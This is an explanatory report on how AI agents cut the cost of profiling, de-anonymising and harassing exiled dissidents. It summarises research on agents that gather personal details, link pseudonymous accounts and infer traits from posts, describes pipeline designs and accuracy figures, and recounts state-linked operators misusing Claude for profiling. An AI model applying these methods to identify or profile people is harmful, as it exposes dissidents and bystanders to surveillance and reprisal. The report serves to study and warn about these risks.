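# AI agents and the cost of surveilling and harassing individual dissidents

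## Why targeting one person used to take many people

Transnational repression is a state's attempt to silence exiles, members of a diaspora or critics who live abroad. At its worst it means murder or abduction, but it also includes surveillance, threats, smears and pressure on relatives who stayed behind. When a state or its proxies use digital technology to do these things, researchers call it digital transnational repression. Schenkkan (2025), in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, used records from the US organisation Freedom House to count 1,219 direct physical incidents from 2014 to 2024, committed by 48 governments in 103 host countries. The count excludes purely digital cases, but Deibert (2026), in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that data on where a victim lives or travels can help someone carry out an assault,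 a kidnapping or a killing.

Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto that has investigated such cases for more than fifteen years. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, by his colleagues Dirks, Aljizawi and others (2026), describes how the Chinese authorities monitor people abroad who belong to persecuted ethnic or religious communities, who have spoken up for democracy, human rights or gender equality, or who have made art the authorities object to. This group is very large, and most people in it have never had a team of officials working on them personally, in large part because such a team costs money.

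Much of the team's work is searching, reading, translating and writing, and an AI agent can now do some of it. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a search engine, a browser or code. The raw material is often open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information about a person or group gathered from public or purchasable sources. The usual product is a dossier, a structured file on one person's identity, contacts, views, habits, location and pressure points. The dossiers Deibert describes may include a victim's home and workplace, usual routes, religious affiliation and social relationships.

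Precision and recall measure how good such work is. Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of the people sought who were found. If a police office wants the names behind 100 anonymous accounts and its analysts put forward 80 names, 60 of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. The errors can harm the 20 people wrongly named. Analysts who name only people they feel sure of will raise precision and usually lower recall.

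### Six steps, six kinds of worker

A campaign against one person breaks down into six steps. Real campaigns skip some steps and return to others, but each step has required a different kind of worker.

1. **Gather.** Someone collects the target's traces: posts, photographs, records, messages, sightings. This was work for informers, hackers, clerks and officials with access to files. In one American case the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a federal law enforcement officer used government databases to help a scheme against Chinese dissidents.
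2. **Link.** An analyst connects a pseudonymous account to a real person, or to that person's other accounts. The technical name is de-anonymisation. It takes patience and a good memory for detail, and often some purchased data.
3. **Infer.** People seldom write down their full politics, their routine and their address in one place. A linguist or regional specialist has to read what they did write, catch the allusions, and work out the rest.
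4. **Write up.** An analyst turns the material into a dossier that an official who has read none of it can act on.
5. **Contact.** An operative approaches the target under a false identity, to win trust, extract information or get a malicious link opened. The operative needs the target's language and has to keep the story straight for weeks.
6. **Harass.** Police officers or paid commenters attack the target in public, commonly through fake accounts, which are social media accounts under an invented or stolen identity. They may also turn to mass reporting, the filing of many false complaints so that a platform restricts the target's own account.

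Engineers keep the systems running, and managers decide whom to target. The steps also depend on each other. Deibert notes that the data in a dossier can be used for highly personal harassment, which is hard to direct at a stranger. For example, someone has to find out where a target's daughter goes to school before an abusive message can mention it.

### What the work has cost in people

East Germany is the usual extreme example. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had roughly one full-time officer for every 188 inhabitants. The Soviet secret police of the 1930s had one for every 5,830, so East Germany had about thirty times as many officers per inhabitant. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs also counted 189,000 Stasi informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million, according to *Citizen Spies* (2008), an article by the German broadcaster DW. Together, officers and informers made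 up about one person in sixty. Over the ministry's whole existence, Müller-Enbergs counted 620,000 informers, around 12,000 of them West Germans.

These people watched a whole society, most of which was not dissident, so the ratio cannot be converted into a cost per target (all labour, computing and fixed costs, divided by the number of people correctly targeted). It does give a sense of how many people broad coverage takes when every observation needs a human observer and every report a human reader. Few governments have been willing to use that many at home. Doing so abroad would be harder still, because a state cannot recruit every tenth caretaker there.

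Online harassment could be done from a desk, but it still needed people to do it. In April 2023 US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, over the harassment of dissidents in the New York area and elsewhere. Lawfare summarises the charges as conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group", which created thousands of fake accounts to attack critics and spread official narratives.

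The complaint describes an operation run like an office. Headquarters set the themes, and officers wrote articles and made videos to order. New members received a written guide to running their accounts, and the group tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who kept several identities going without detection. Officers had a standing order against one well-known critic, which they carried out with death threats and demands that the American authorities arrest the victim. Others broke into activists' video meetings and drowned them out with loud music and screaming. These are still allegations. The defendants, whom prosecutors believe to be in China, are at large, and no court has tried the evidence. Thousands of accounts among 34 named people means that each officer ran many, though the group may have had members whom the complaint does not name.

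The best record of what such work sells for is a set of more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a private Shanghai contractor that hacks for the Chinese police, intelligence service and military. An unknown person posted the files on 16 February 2024. Hotham and Teng (2024) reported for the news agency AFP that China's foreign ministry said it was "not aware" of the case. Researchers who have studied the files treat them as genuine but caution that many are sales documents.

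i-Soon was small. The French security company behind HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* puts the staff at roughly 70; Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*, found about 130 different names on the leaked rosters. The discrepancy probably reflects turnover, since employees complained constantly about pay. A company presentation that Germany's domestic intelligence service examined, in BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), advertises more than 70 people in its hacking units alone: a research team, three "penetration teams" and a support team. That looks generous. One of i-Soon's own engineers wrote in 2022 that only four or five people in the department could actually break into anything, a remark Bernsen quotes from the chat logs.

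Skilled labour was scarce, then, and yet it was not expensive by the hour. Most staff on two of the technical teams earned between 5,600 and 9,000 yuan a month in 2022, or something like $9,000 to $15,000 a year. The customers paid a good deal more:

- $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox that i-Soon successfully hacked, with a further fee for analysing the contents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of the company's staff.
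- $100,000 for software to hack accounts on X and help run disinformation campaigns, and $278,000 for a trove of personal information behind accounts on platforms such as Telegram and Facebook, according to the Star Tribune.
- 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (up to about €103,000) for the products on a leaked price list, which a later part of BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* reproduces.

So the cheapest inbox cost a police bureau about as much as a year of a junior technician's time. The $278,000 trove is harder to interpret because the linking was sold in bulk, and if it covered many thousands of accounts, each identity was cheap. Bernsen describes two senior employees discussing how to link accounts on QQ, a Chinese messaging service, to the people behind them by matching the accounts with device addresses and other purchased data, a method that had mixed success.

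The indictment also shows how many people could be involved in targeting one dissident. Prosecutors made it public in March 2025, along with other cases that brought the number of accused to twelve (Fortune, 2025). It alleges that between 2017 and 2019, i-Soon repeatedly broke into accounts belonging to an opponent of the Chinese government in the United States and to his associates. It names five i-Soon employees who took part, including the chief executive and the chief operating officer, and two police officers who directed them. These seven people did not work on him full time, and i-Soon served at least 43 different security bureaus during this period, but the involvement of its two top executives suggests that the job was not routine.

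Contacting targets was also slow, because internal rules barred employees from sending deceptive messages in batches and required them to chat with each target before sending a link. Under rules like these, the number of targets depends on how many employees can hold a conversation.

Prosecutors say that i-Soon's victims interested the government partly because they were prominent critics. This is what we would expect if cost limited targeting to people who seemed worth the money, but it is weak evidence, because investigators are also more likely to notice prominent victims. Cost also didn't always limit targeting in this way. i-Soon sometimes hacked on its own initiative and tried to sell the results afterwards, and in September 2017 it allegedly sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses in China from which people, prominent or not, had visited a critical newspaper's website.

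### Cost as a protection of privacy

Well before language models, American judges and lawyers recognised that the effort needed to gather information about people helps protect them. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for one man's "rap sheet", its compiled record of his arrests and convictions. The US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold it on privacy grounds, even though much of what a rap sheet contains is already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court reasoned that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" because hardly anyone will take the trouble to collect them, and that a single computerised summary removes this protection.

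It is easy to go from there to building dossiers. Compiling an open-source intelligence (OSINT) file on someone can harm them even if each fact in it is public.

*United States v. Jones* (2012) applied similar reasoning to physical surveillance. Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, but the majority based its decision on the physical trespass against the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, considered the trespass irrelevant. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Before GPS made it easy and cheap, four weeks of constant watching would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually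 important investigation could have justified that.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) provides the figures that Alito did not. An FBI agent's average pay and benefits, $130,962 a year for 2,600 working hours, come to about $50 an hour. Following someone covertly takes about five agents, positioned to cover every direction the target might go, which costs $250 an hour on foot or $275 with five cars. A "beeper", the radio transmitter of the 1970s and 1980s, still needs two agents in a car within a few miles of the target. A GPS device needs two agents for an hour to install it and another hour to remove it, which costs $200, plus a $40 monthly fee.

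| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit on foot, five agents | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| One car following a beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Phone tracking by the carrier, dearest rate | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking by the carrier, cheapest rate | $0.04 | $30 |

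Following someone with five cars costs about 770 times as much as tracking them by GPS (Bankston and Soltani say nearly 775), and using a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much. Five cars cost only about two and a half times as much as a beeper. The largest drop in cost comes when human agents no longer have to be on duty during the tracking. Earlier improvements in equipment saved much less because somebody still had to sit in the car.

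Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from this: if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should apply. They compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so GPS easily fails the test against the beeper, while the beeper passes against the five cars. These results match the Supreme Court's decisions, including the one in 1983 that allowed beeper tracking on public roads. The rule draws on the legal scholar Harry Surden's notion of "structural" privacy rights, under which a physical or technical obstacle protects people much as a law would, until new technology removes it and lawmakers or judges have to replace it.

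One objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, and the Court had said something similar in the 1983 case. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome improvements in efficiency but object to sudden, radical increases in police power without new legal limits. They concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but a judge can apply it without guessing what ordinary people expect. The Court has not adopted the rule, although in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required police to get a warrant for the location history that phone companies hold.

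The legal remedy does little for exiles, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind a police ministry in Beijing or Tehran. If cheap technology removes the practical obstacle to surveillance, no foreign judge can order that ministry to restore it. Exiles therefore depended more on the high cost of surveillance for protection than the suspects in these American cases did.

Bankston and Soltani acknowledge that their hourly figures count the cost of acquiring a location but exclude equipment and the later work of reviewing the data. Excluding review may matter little for a car's movements, but it matters a great deal for a dissident's correspondence. In the i-Soon files, HarfangLab was surprised to find so many platforms for handling stolen data in a catalogue it had expected to be full of intrusion tools. One platform took in stolen email, made it searchable, charted who wrote to whom and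 listed every person it detected with name, age, gender and nationality. HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon's main difficulty was processing data, since the company and its clients could steal more than their analysts could handle. The software did some of the sorting with deep-learning methods that preceded today's language models. Analysts still had to read the mail, and the police paid extra when i-Soon's own staff did the reading.

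## Gathering a person's traces and linking their accounts

Reading was the bottleneck at i-Soon, and it is also most of the work in the first two steps of a campaign against one person. Gathering traces means reading pages that may not concern the target, and linking accounts means reading two sets of posts to judge whether one person wrote both. Language models do this reading quickly, and several research groups have measured how well they do it and what it costs.

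### Starting from a name

An agent given a person's name and workplace can search for their other details without human help. It queries a search engine, reads the results and opens the page that looks most useful. If that page gives an email address but no phone number, the agent follows a link that might lead to a staff directory and reads that page too. It can also search for something it has just found, such as a former employer. Once it has the details its operator wanted, or has reached its search limit, it combines what it found into a single answer.

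Scraping software could already collect contact details from websites, but a programmer had to adapt it to each site's layout. An agent can handle unfamiliar layouts, so one instruction works for every site.

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on computer science professors at ten leading universities. They gave the agent only the name of a university, and it had to list the professors there and find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. For comparison, they also ran the same models from memory alone, and with a search engine but without the ability to open pages. Human annotators checked the answers.

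With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the full agent listed 570 professors. It found a correct email address for 95.9% of them, an office for 91.2%, a web page for 77.7% and a phone number for 71.4%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 612 and did better on web pages but worse on phone numbers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task on privacy grounds.

Students have less of a presence online, so the models had to follow links to find them reliably. When Kim and colleagues asked for the students in 50 professors' research groups, GPT-4o reached 99% precision and 99% recall with link-following and did very badly without it. Claude did slightly worse because it stopped searching sooner. If a link did not clearly lead to a list of students, GPT-4o opened it anyway, while Claude tended to report that the site had no list. As a result, Claude missed the students on a tenth of the professors'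 sites.

Kim and colleagues scored the agents generously, asking each question about a professor's details five times and counting a success if any of the five answers was right. An operative who receives three different phone numbers for one person does not know which to call. The reported average of 9.1 seconds and 2.2 cents per person is for the weaker agent, which could search but not open pages. The better agent has more text to read and would cost more.

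A fuller profile costs more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a person's full name and affiliation and looks for anything it can establish about them. They report that it took no more than ten minutes and less than $3 per person, that over 90% of the facts it produced were accurate, and that it outperformed human analysts.

### Where the search goes wrong

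Agents mix up people who share a name. The search-only agent in the professors' experiment saw just the short extracts under each search result. These often ran together the details of several professors, and the agent then attributed one person's phone number to another. Usernames are no more reliable, since two strangers may have picked the same one. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) reports that programs that check for a username across many sites can produce a lot of false positives.

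Pages also go out of date. A university may leave a staff page up for years after the person has moved, so an agent that finds both the old and the new address has to work out which is current. Merging conflicting evidence was one of the three main difficulties Chen and colleagues had to solve, along with starting from very little and filtering out noise. But outdated information can also hurt the target. In cases they examined, AI search services still returned personal details, including phone numbers, after users had deleted the original posts.

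Models also invent information. Without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 1,384 supposed computer science professors, but only 795 (57%) were real ones. Web access greatly reduces this problem because the model can copy names from a page instead of generating plausible ones. A fabricated detail that would be a nuisance to a headhunter may send police to a stranger's home.

Much of what people post is not on the open web. Casoria and Romano found that accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok are public by default, but Facebook shows posts only to friends unless the user changes the setting, and LinkedIn shows less of a profile to people further from its owner's network. Platforms also restrict automated collection.

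The effect also appears in another experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which agents wrote personalised emails using whatever they could find about 60 volunteers. At most 12.1% of the academics said an email contained nothing accurate about them. Among people working outside universities, the figure reached 40.7%, even when the agent had searched the web. An exile who gives talks and interviews is probably more like the academics, while one who has only attended a few demonstrations is probably more like the other group.

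A security ministry has police records as well as the open web, and it can buy stolen data from a company like i-Soon. Experiments that limit an agent to public pages therefore understate what the same agent could assemble with access to a state's files.

### Starting from an anonymous account

De-anonymisation works in the opposite direction, from posts to a name. Chen and colleagues give a constructed example in which a student posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a security conference, with the name blacked out. Another post from the same account praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the user's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so an agent can combine these details to find the student's name.

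To measure how often this works, researchers need anonymous accounts whose owners they already know. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what remained. The agent searched the web on its own and correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67% recall). It named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). It declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

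Results on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, were more mixed. The agent named 13 of 25 academics and got 5 wrong. It named only 9 of 36 people asking for career advice, probably because their posts were mostly generic talk about software jobs, and got 1 wrong.

All these people had revealed who they were somewhere. Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on scientists who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had interviewed them about their use of AI and published the transcripts with partial redactions. Of 33 who talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. The researchers had no confirmed identities to check against, so they judged the matches by hand.

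Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish papers. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attempt to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also cover office workers and people in creative jobs, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Wen and Li had no answer key, so they could not tell how many identifications they had missed or wrongly rejected, and the true rate might be higher. Still, 3.4% is far below 67%, and it is the only one of these figures that covers a broad group of people who had not already revealed their identities.

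To be able to check identifications against known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had taken part in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then tested 15 configurations of recent models, allowing those that could search up to ten searches per interview. The five strongest configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

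Once the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the agent identified them in more than 88% of cases. So the hard part is getting the person to turn up in a search, which depends a good deal on how much about them is online. Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without any search, using what they had learned in training. Such knowledge should help much less against someone obscure.

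Removing names did little to stop the agents from identifying people. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that agents had previously solved, and at least one agent still solved 85.3% of them. A person's job, career history and interests were often enough to identify them.

Records of movement can also reveal a person's name. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), researchers gave an agent simulated location traces based on consenting participants. Using only public information, the agent named the right person in 72% of the cases where the evidence pointed to just one. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. The next section covers working out a location from posts or photographs.

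### Matching thousands of accounts at once

An agent that searches the web for one person at a time is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system, which takes two collections of profiles and looks for people who appear in both.

The older way of linking accounts goes back to an attack by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymized film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compares tables of attributes and gives more weight to rare ones, so a shared obscure programming language counts for much more than a shared mention of London. It works on structured data such as ratings, but people's posts are unstructured.

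The new system has four stages. First, a language model summarizes each person's posts in a short profile. The system then turns every profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and finds the 100 closest candidates for each person sought. Next, a cheap model reads those candidates and picks the likeliest match or none. Finally, a stronger model compares the pick with the person sought and gives a confidence score. The operator can trade recall for precision by accepting only matches above a chosen score.

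Lermen and colleagues tested the system on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. They set the threshold for accepting a match so that a fixed share of the accepted matches was correct, then counted how many people the system had found.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
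| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the strictest setting, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes, while the older method found one person. A language model had prepared the older method's data by extracting 332 kinds of attribute from the Hacker News posts, so the gap must come largely from the new system's richer profiles and how it compares them. Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble the target but poor at identifying the target among them. The reasoning stage alone raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%.

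The more a person writes, the easier it is to link their accounts. In another test, the system had to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a large film forum with the same users' comments in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it found 8.5% of the users overall. That share rose from 3.1% among users who had discussed just one film in both places to 48.1% among those who had discussed ten or more.

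A third test more closely resembles the situation of someone who drops a compromised account and opens a new one. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, discarded the year in between, and mixed the later parts into a pool of 10,000 candidates. The system reconnected the two parts for about a third of the users at 99% precision. It matched them by what they had written over the years about where they lived, their work and their hobbies.

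### Larger pools and missing matches

Real platforms have more than 89,000 users. Lermen and colleagues measured how recall on the LinkedIn test falls as the pool of candidates grows, then extrapolated the trend to larger pools.

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
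| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0.0% |

All these figures are at 90% precision. The fitted line for a pool of N candidates is recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N), so recall falls by only about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. The last row extrapolates to a pool a thousand times larger than any tested, so its estimate is not very reliable.

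For exiles, the small candidate pools at the top of the table may matter more than the large ones at the bottom. A police office trying to identify who writes an anonymous Tibetan-language account that appears to post from Toronto may have a few thousand candidates rather than a million, and informers or membership lists could bring the number down to hundreds.

A different problem is that the person sought may not be in the pool. In the tests so far, every profile had a true match somewhere. A ministry that takes a list of known activists and looks for their secret accounts will find that many of them have none, and every match it accepts for such a person is false. Lermen and colleagues write the resulting precision as

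precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people sought who have a match in the pool. For those people, T is how often the system finds the right match and W is how often it picks a wrong one. For the rest, F is how often it names someone even though there is no match.

Precision depends heavily on π. If, for illustration, T is 50%, W is 2% and F is 1%, precision is 96% when everyone has a match. When only one person in a hundred has one, precision drops to 33%, so two out of three accusations are false even though the system is no worse. The operator can compensate by raising the threshold, which gives fewer but more reliable matches. When Lermen and colleagues did this, recall at 90% precision settled at around 9%, even when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

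Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since the people they tested had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and so were not very careful. They argue that the rate of false accusations should still apply, because a well-calibrated system will return no match when it cannot find one.

Good models can plausibly tell when their answers are unreliable, but it is not safe to assume that all models can. Wen and Li asked their agents to label each answer with a level of confidence. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%, so an operator can filter out most of the errors at almost no cost. But without web search, the precision of the most confident answers from one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, fell from 99% to 55%. Two other open-weight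 models reported lower confidence without search, as they should. An agent investigating someone who has left little on the web is in a similar position, and whether it withholds an answer or accuses the wrong person may depend on which model the operator uses.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users no longer have "practical obscurity", the phrase the US Supreme Court used about scattered police records. The evidence supports this conclusion for people who post often and about their own lives. It is much weaker for people who post rarely, and most of the participants in the interview collection were never identified. Campaigners tend to belong to the first group, because an account that rarely posts has little influence.

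They also point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues their system uses. But nobody needs to pay an investigator for hours of work on each account any longer.

### A test set in two protest movements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a test around protesters, who are closer to the people a security service looks for than programmers and film fans are. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes 200 tasks set in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and the other in Kolkata. A model generated the content of the protesters' accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The model under test had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into those of interest to an investigation, their close associates, and bystanders.

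There were 68 easy tasks, 68 medium and 64 hard. The harder ones involved, for example, more accounts and sparser evidence connecting them, and some of the fictional protesters took more care to keep their identities separate.

Anthropic scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The police office in the earlier example, with 75% precision and 60% recall, would have an F1 of 67%. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. An analyst who links every account to every other will find all the true links, for a recall of 100%, but if only a tenth of the links are right, F1 is 18%, where an ordinary average would be 55%. A drawback here is that F1 gives false links and missed links equal weight. If the office's precision and recall were swapped, its F1 would still be 67%, although it would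 name more innocent people. Recall at a fixed high precision, which Lermen and colleagues report, is more informative about the danger of false accusations.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, was the best at linking accounts at all three difficulty levels. The highest possible score is probably below 100%, because some posts do not contain enough evidence to link two accounts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more noise and more careful protesters. Kimi K3 matched two of Anthropic's stronger models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, at sorting people into categories.

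Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its own models lead and that open-weight ones are worrying, but Wen and Li, who work at a university, also found the open-weight Kimi K3 among the five best models in their test. It seems to trail the leaders only in handling careful targets, so the gap does not protect careless ones. Because operators can run the model on their own machines, no company can stop them by closing an account.

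The median case contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read it, and much longer to analyse it properly. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to deliver a complete assessment of a case that long, nearly fourteen times as fast as the analyst could read it. The human figure covers only reading time, so it doesn't show whether an experienced analyst would have linked the accounts more accurately.

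The artificial posts are the main weakness. Anthropic admits that they are repetitive and sound unnatural, and treats the scores as a rough comparison between models, not as a measure of how well any of them would do against real people. Repeated phrases could make linking accounts too easy if the same character reuses them, or too hard if all the characters sound alike. Real protesters also quote each other, share accounts and switch languages mid-sentence.

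Casoria and Romano did use real participants' public profiles, and their system reached an F1 of 97.3%, but it only extracted facts from the profiles, which is a much simpler job than linking accounts. Linking works well on accounts that are artificial or whose owners had not been hiding, but nobody has published a controlled test on real dissidents who were trying not to be found, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one ethically.

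### A profiling system linked to Iran

The clearest case of automated gathering outside the laboratory is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, whom Anthropic links to Iran and tracks as GTG-30004, used Claude to build and run an automated system for profiling individuals from open sources. The targets were people inside and outside the Israeli government and organisations of the Jewish diaspora. The system profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the diaspora, and the operator also tried to produce intelligence reports on Americans.

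The operator already had a list of targets and used the system to add to the information in it. Starting from a name is the easier of the two tasks in this section, and Kim and colleagues' agents could do a simple version of it with models from 2024. The operator did not need the best models either. Anthropic found Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in its surveillance cases, but none from the Mythos class, which performed best on the account-linking test.

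Anthropic says that Claude sped up the collection and analysis, but does not say by how much or how many of the profiles were accurate. It also does not describe any harm to the people profiled. The same operator was also using Claude to disguise a program for stealing passwords, which suggests that the profiles may have been meant to help with break-ins, though Anthropic does not draw that connection.

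Evidence from real operations is thinner for account linking. The same Anthropic report describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who had Claude match identities across platforms, using messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels that Uyghurs in Syria and people around them might use. The operator had first extracted the messages with other tools, so Claude could work with messages from closed groups, which an agent limited to the open web could not have read.

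## Inferring beliefs, traits and location

Linking someone's accounts gives an operator more posts to read, but the posts seldom state what a security service wants to know. Few people publish their address, and critics of a government that punishes criticism may avoid posting about politics altogether. A linguist or regional specialist used to infer these details. Language models can now infer many of them, and researchers have tested how well they do so for personal traits, political views and location.

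### Clues in ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn", a right turn from the left-hand lane that is particularly common in Melbourne. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, named the city, although the user had only described a routine.

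Models can do this because their training text includes a vast number of people talking about where they live and what they do. They learn to associate an expression with the group that uses it most. Most clues are weak alone, but together they narrow the possibilities. If the same user remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, that suggests their age. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone choosing a car who worries about fitting into a small Mazda, which hints at their height.

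A language model needs only an instruction to infer a writer's traits from text. Earlier programs could also do this, but someone first had to collect labelled examples and train a separate classifier, usually for one or two traits such as age and sex.

### Personal traits

Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer personal traits from 520 Reddit profiles. They first read the profiles and labelled what they could infer about eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). For location it scored 86%, and it still scored 55% after a commercial tool blanked out the names of places, people and organisations.

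These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not truth. The readers could also use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, but if a user had lied about their age, the readers and the model could both have believed it, and the test would have counted the model's answer as correct.

The labelling took 112 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Staab and colleagues describe this as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed ratio somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because it compares total human working hours with the clock time of eight processes running in parallel. Per process, the model was about 30 times as fast as a person. Running the processes in parallel doesn't affect the cost ratio, since GPT-4 cost less than four cents per profile and the human readers more than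 four dollars.

Later systems divide the work among several agents. Du and colleagues built a system in which one agent plans, another fetches posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth compares them with the profile so far and resolves contradictions. On a set of artificial profiles, it inferred occupation with 95.4% accuracy and age with 80.6%, compared with 73.9% and 69.4% for the single-step method of Staab and colleagues. Both methods used GPT-4 for the inference.

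Du and colleagues also ran the system on 250 very active Reddit users without telling it which traits to look for. It recorded an average of 86 details per person. More than half concerned sensitive matters that would not easily identify anyone, such as health and family. Some users had written about an addiction or being the victim of a crime. An agency looking for ways to pressure someone would probably find such details more useful than a job title.

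The more openly users identified themselves, the less they tended to reveal about their private lives. This precaution is sensible, but it fails if someone links a person's candid account to the one under their own name.

The system took about 30 seconds to analyze a Twitter profile, at a cost of $0.59 in 2024 prices. A human needed about an hour. Llama-3, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own machines, got 82% to 84% of the details right, compared with 86% to 90% for GPT-4. An operator who uses an open-weight model to avoid an AI company's safeguards therefore loses little accuracy.

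Longer profiles also contain more mistakes. Chen and colleagues compared their profiling agent with human experts on 30 computer scientists who had consented.

| Who did the search | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with Qwen3 | 19 | 78% | 2 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
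| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

Chen and colleagues report a headline result of over 90% accuracy in under ten minutes, but only the GPT-4o version achieved both, and it refused the task for 30% of the people. The Gemini version found about 89 correct facts per person, nearly six times as many as the experts, but also produced about seven false ones. Someone who relies on the profile has to find the errors or risk acting on them.

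Attaching the evidence to each conclusion can make that easier. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers traits with 86.7% accuracy on artificial profiles and cites the posts behind more than 98% of its predictions. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers removed the cited posts than when they removed the same number of random posts, so the citations seem mostly genuine. The researchers intended the citations to help people find and rewrite the few posts that give them away, but an analyst could use them to check a profile.

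### Political views

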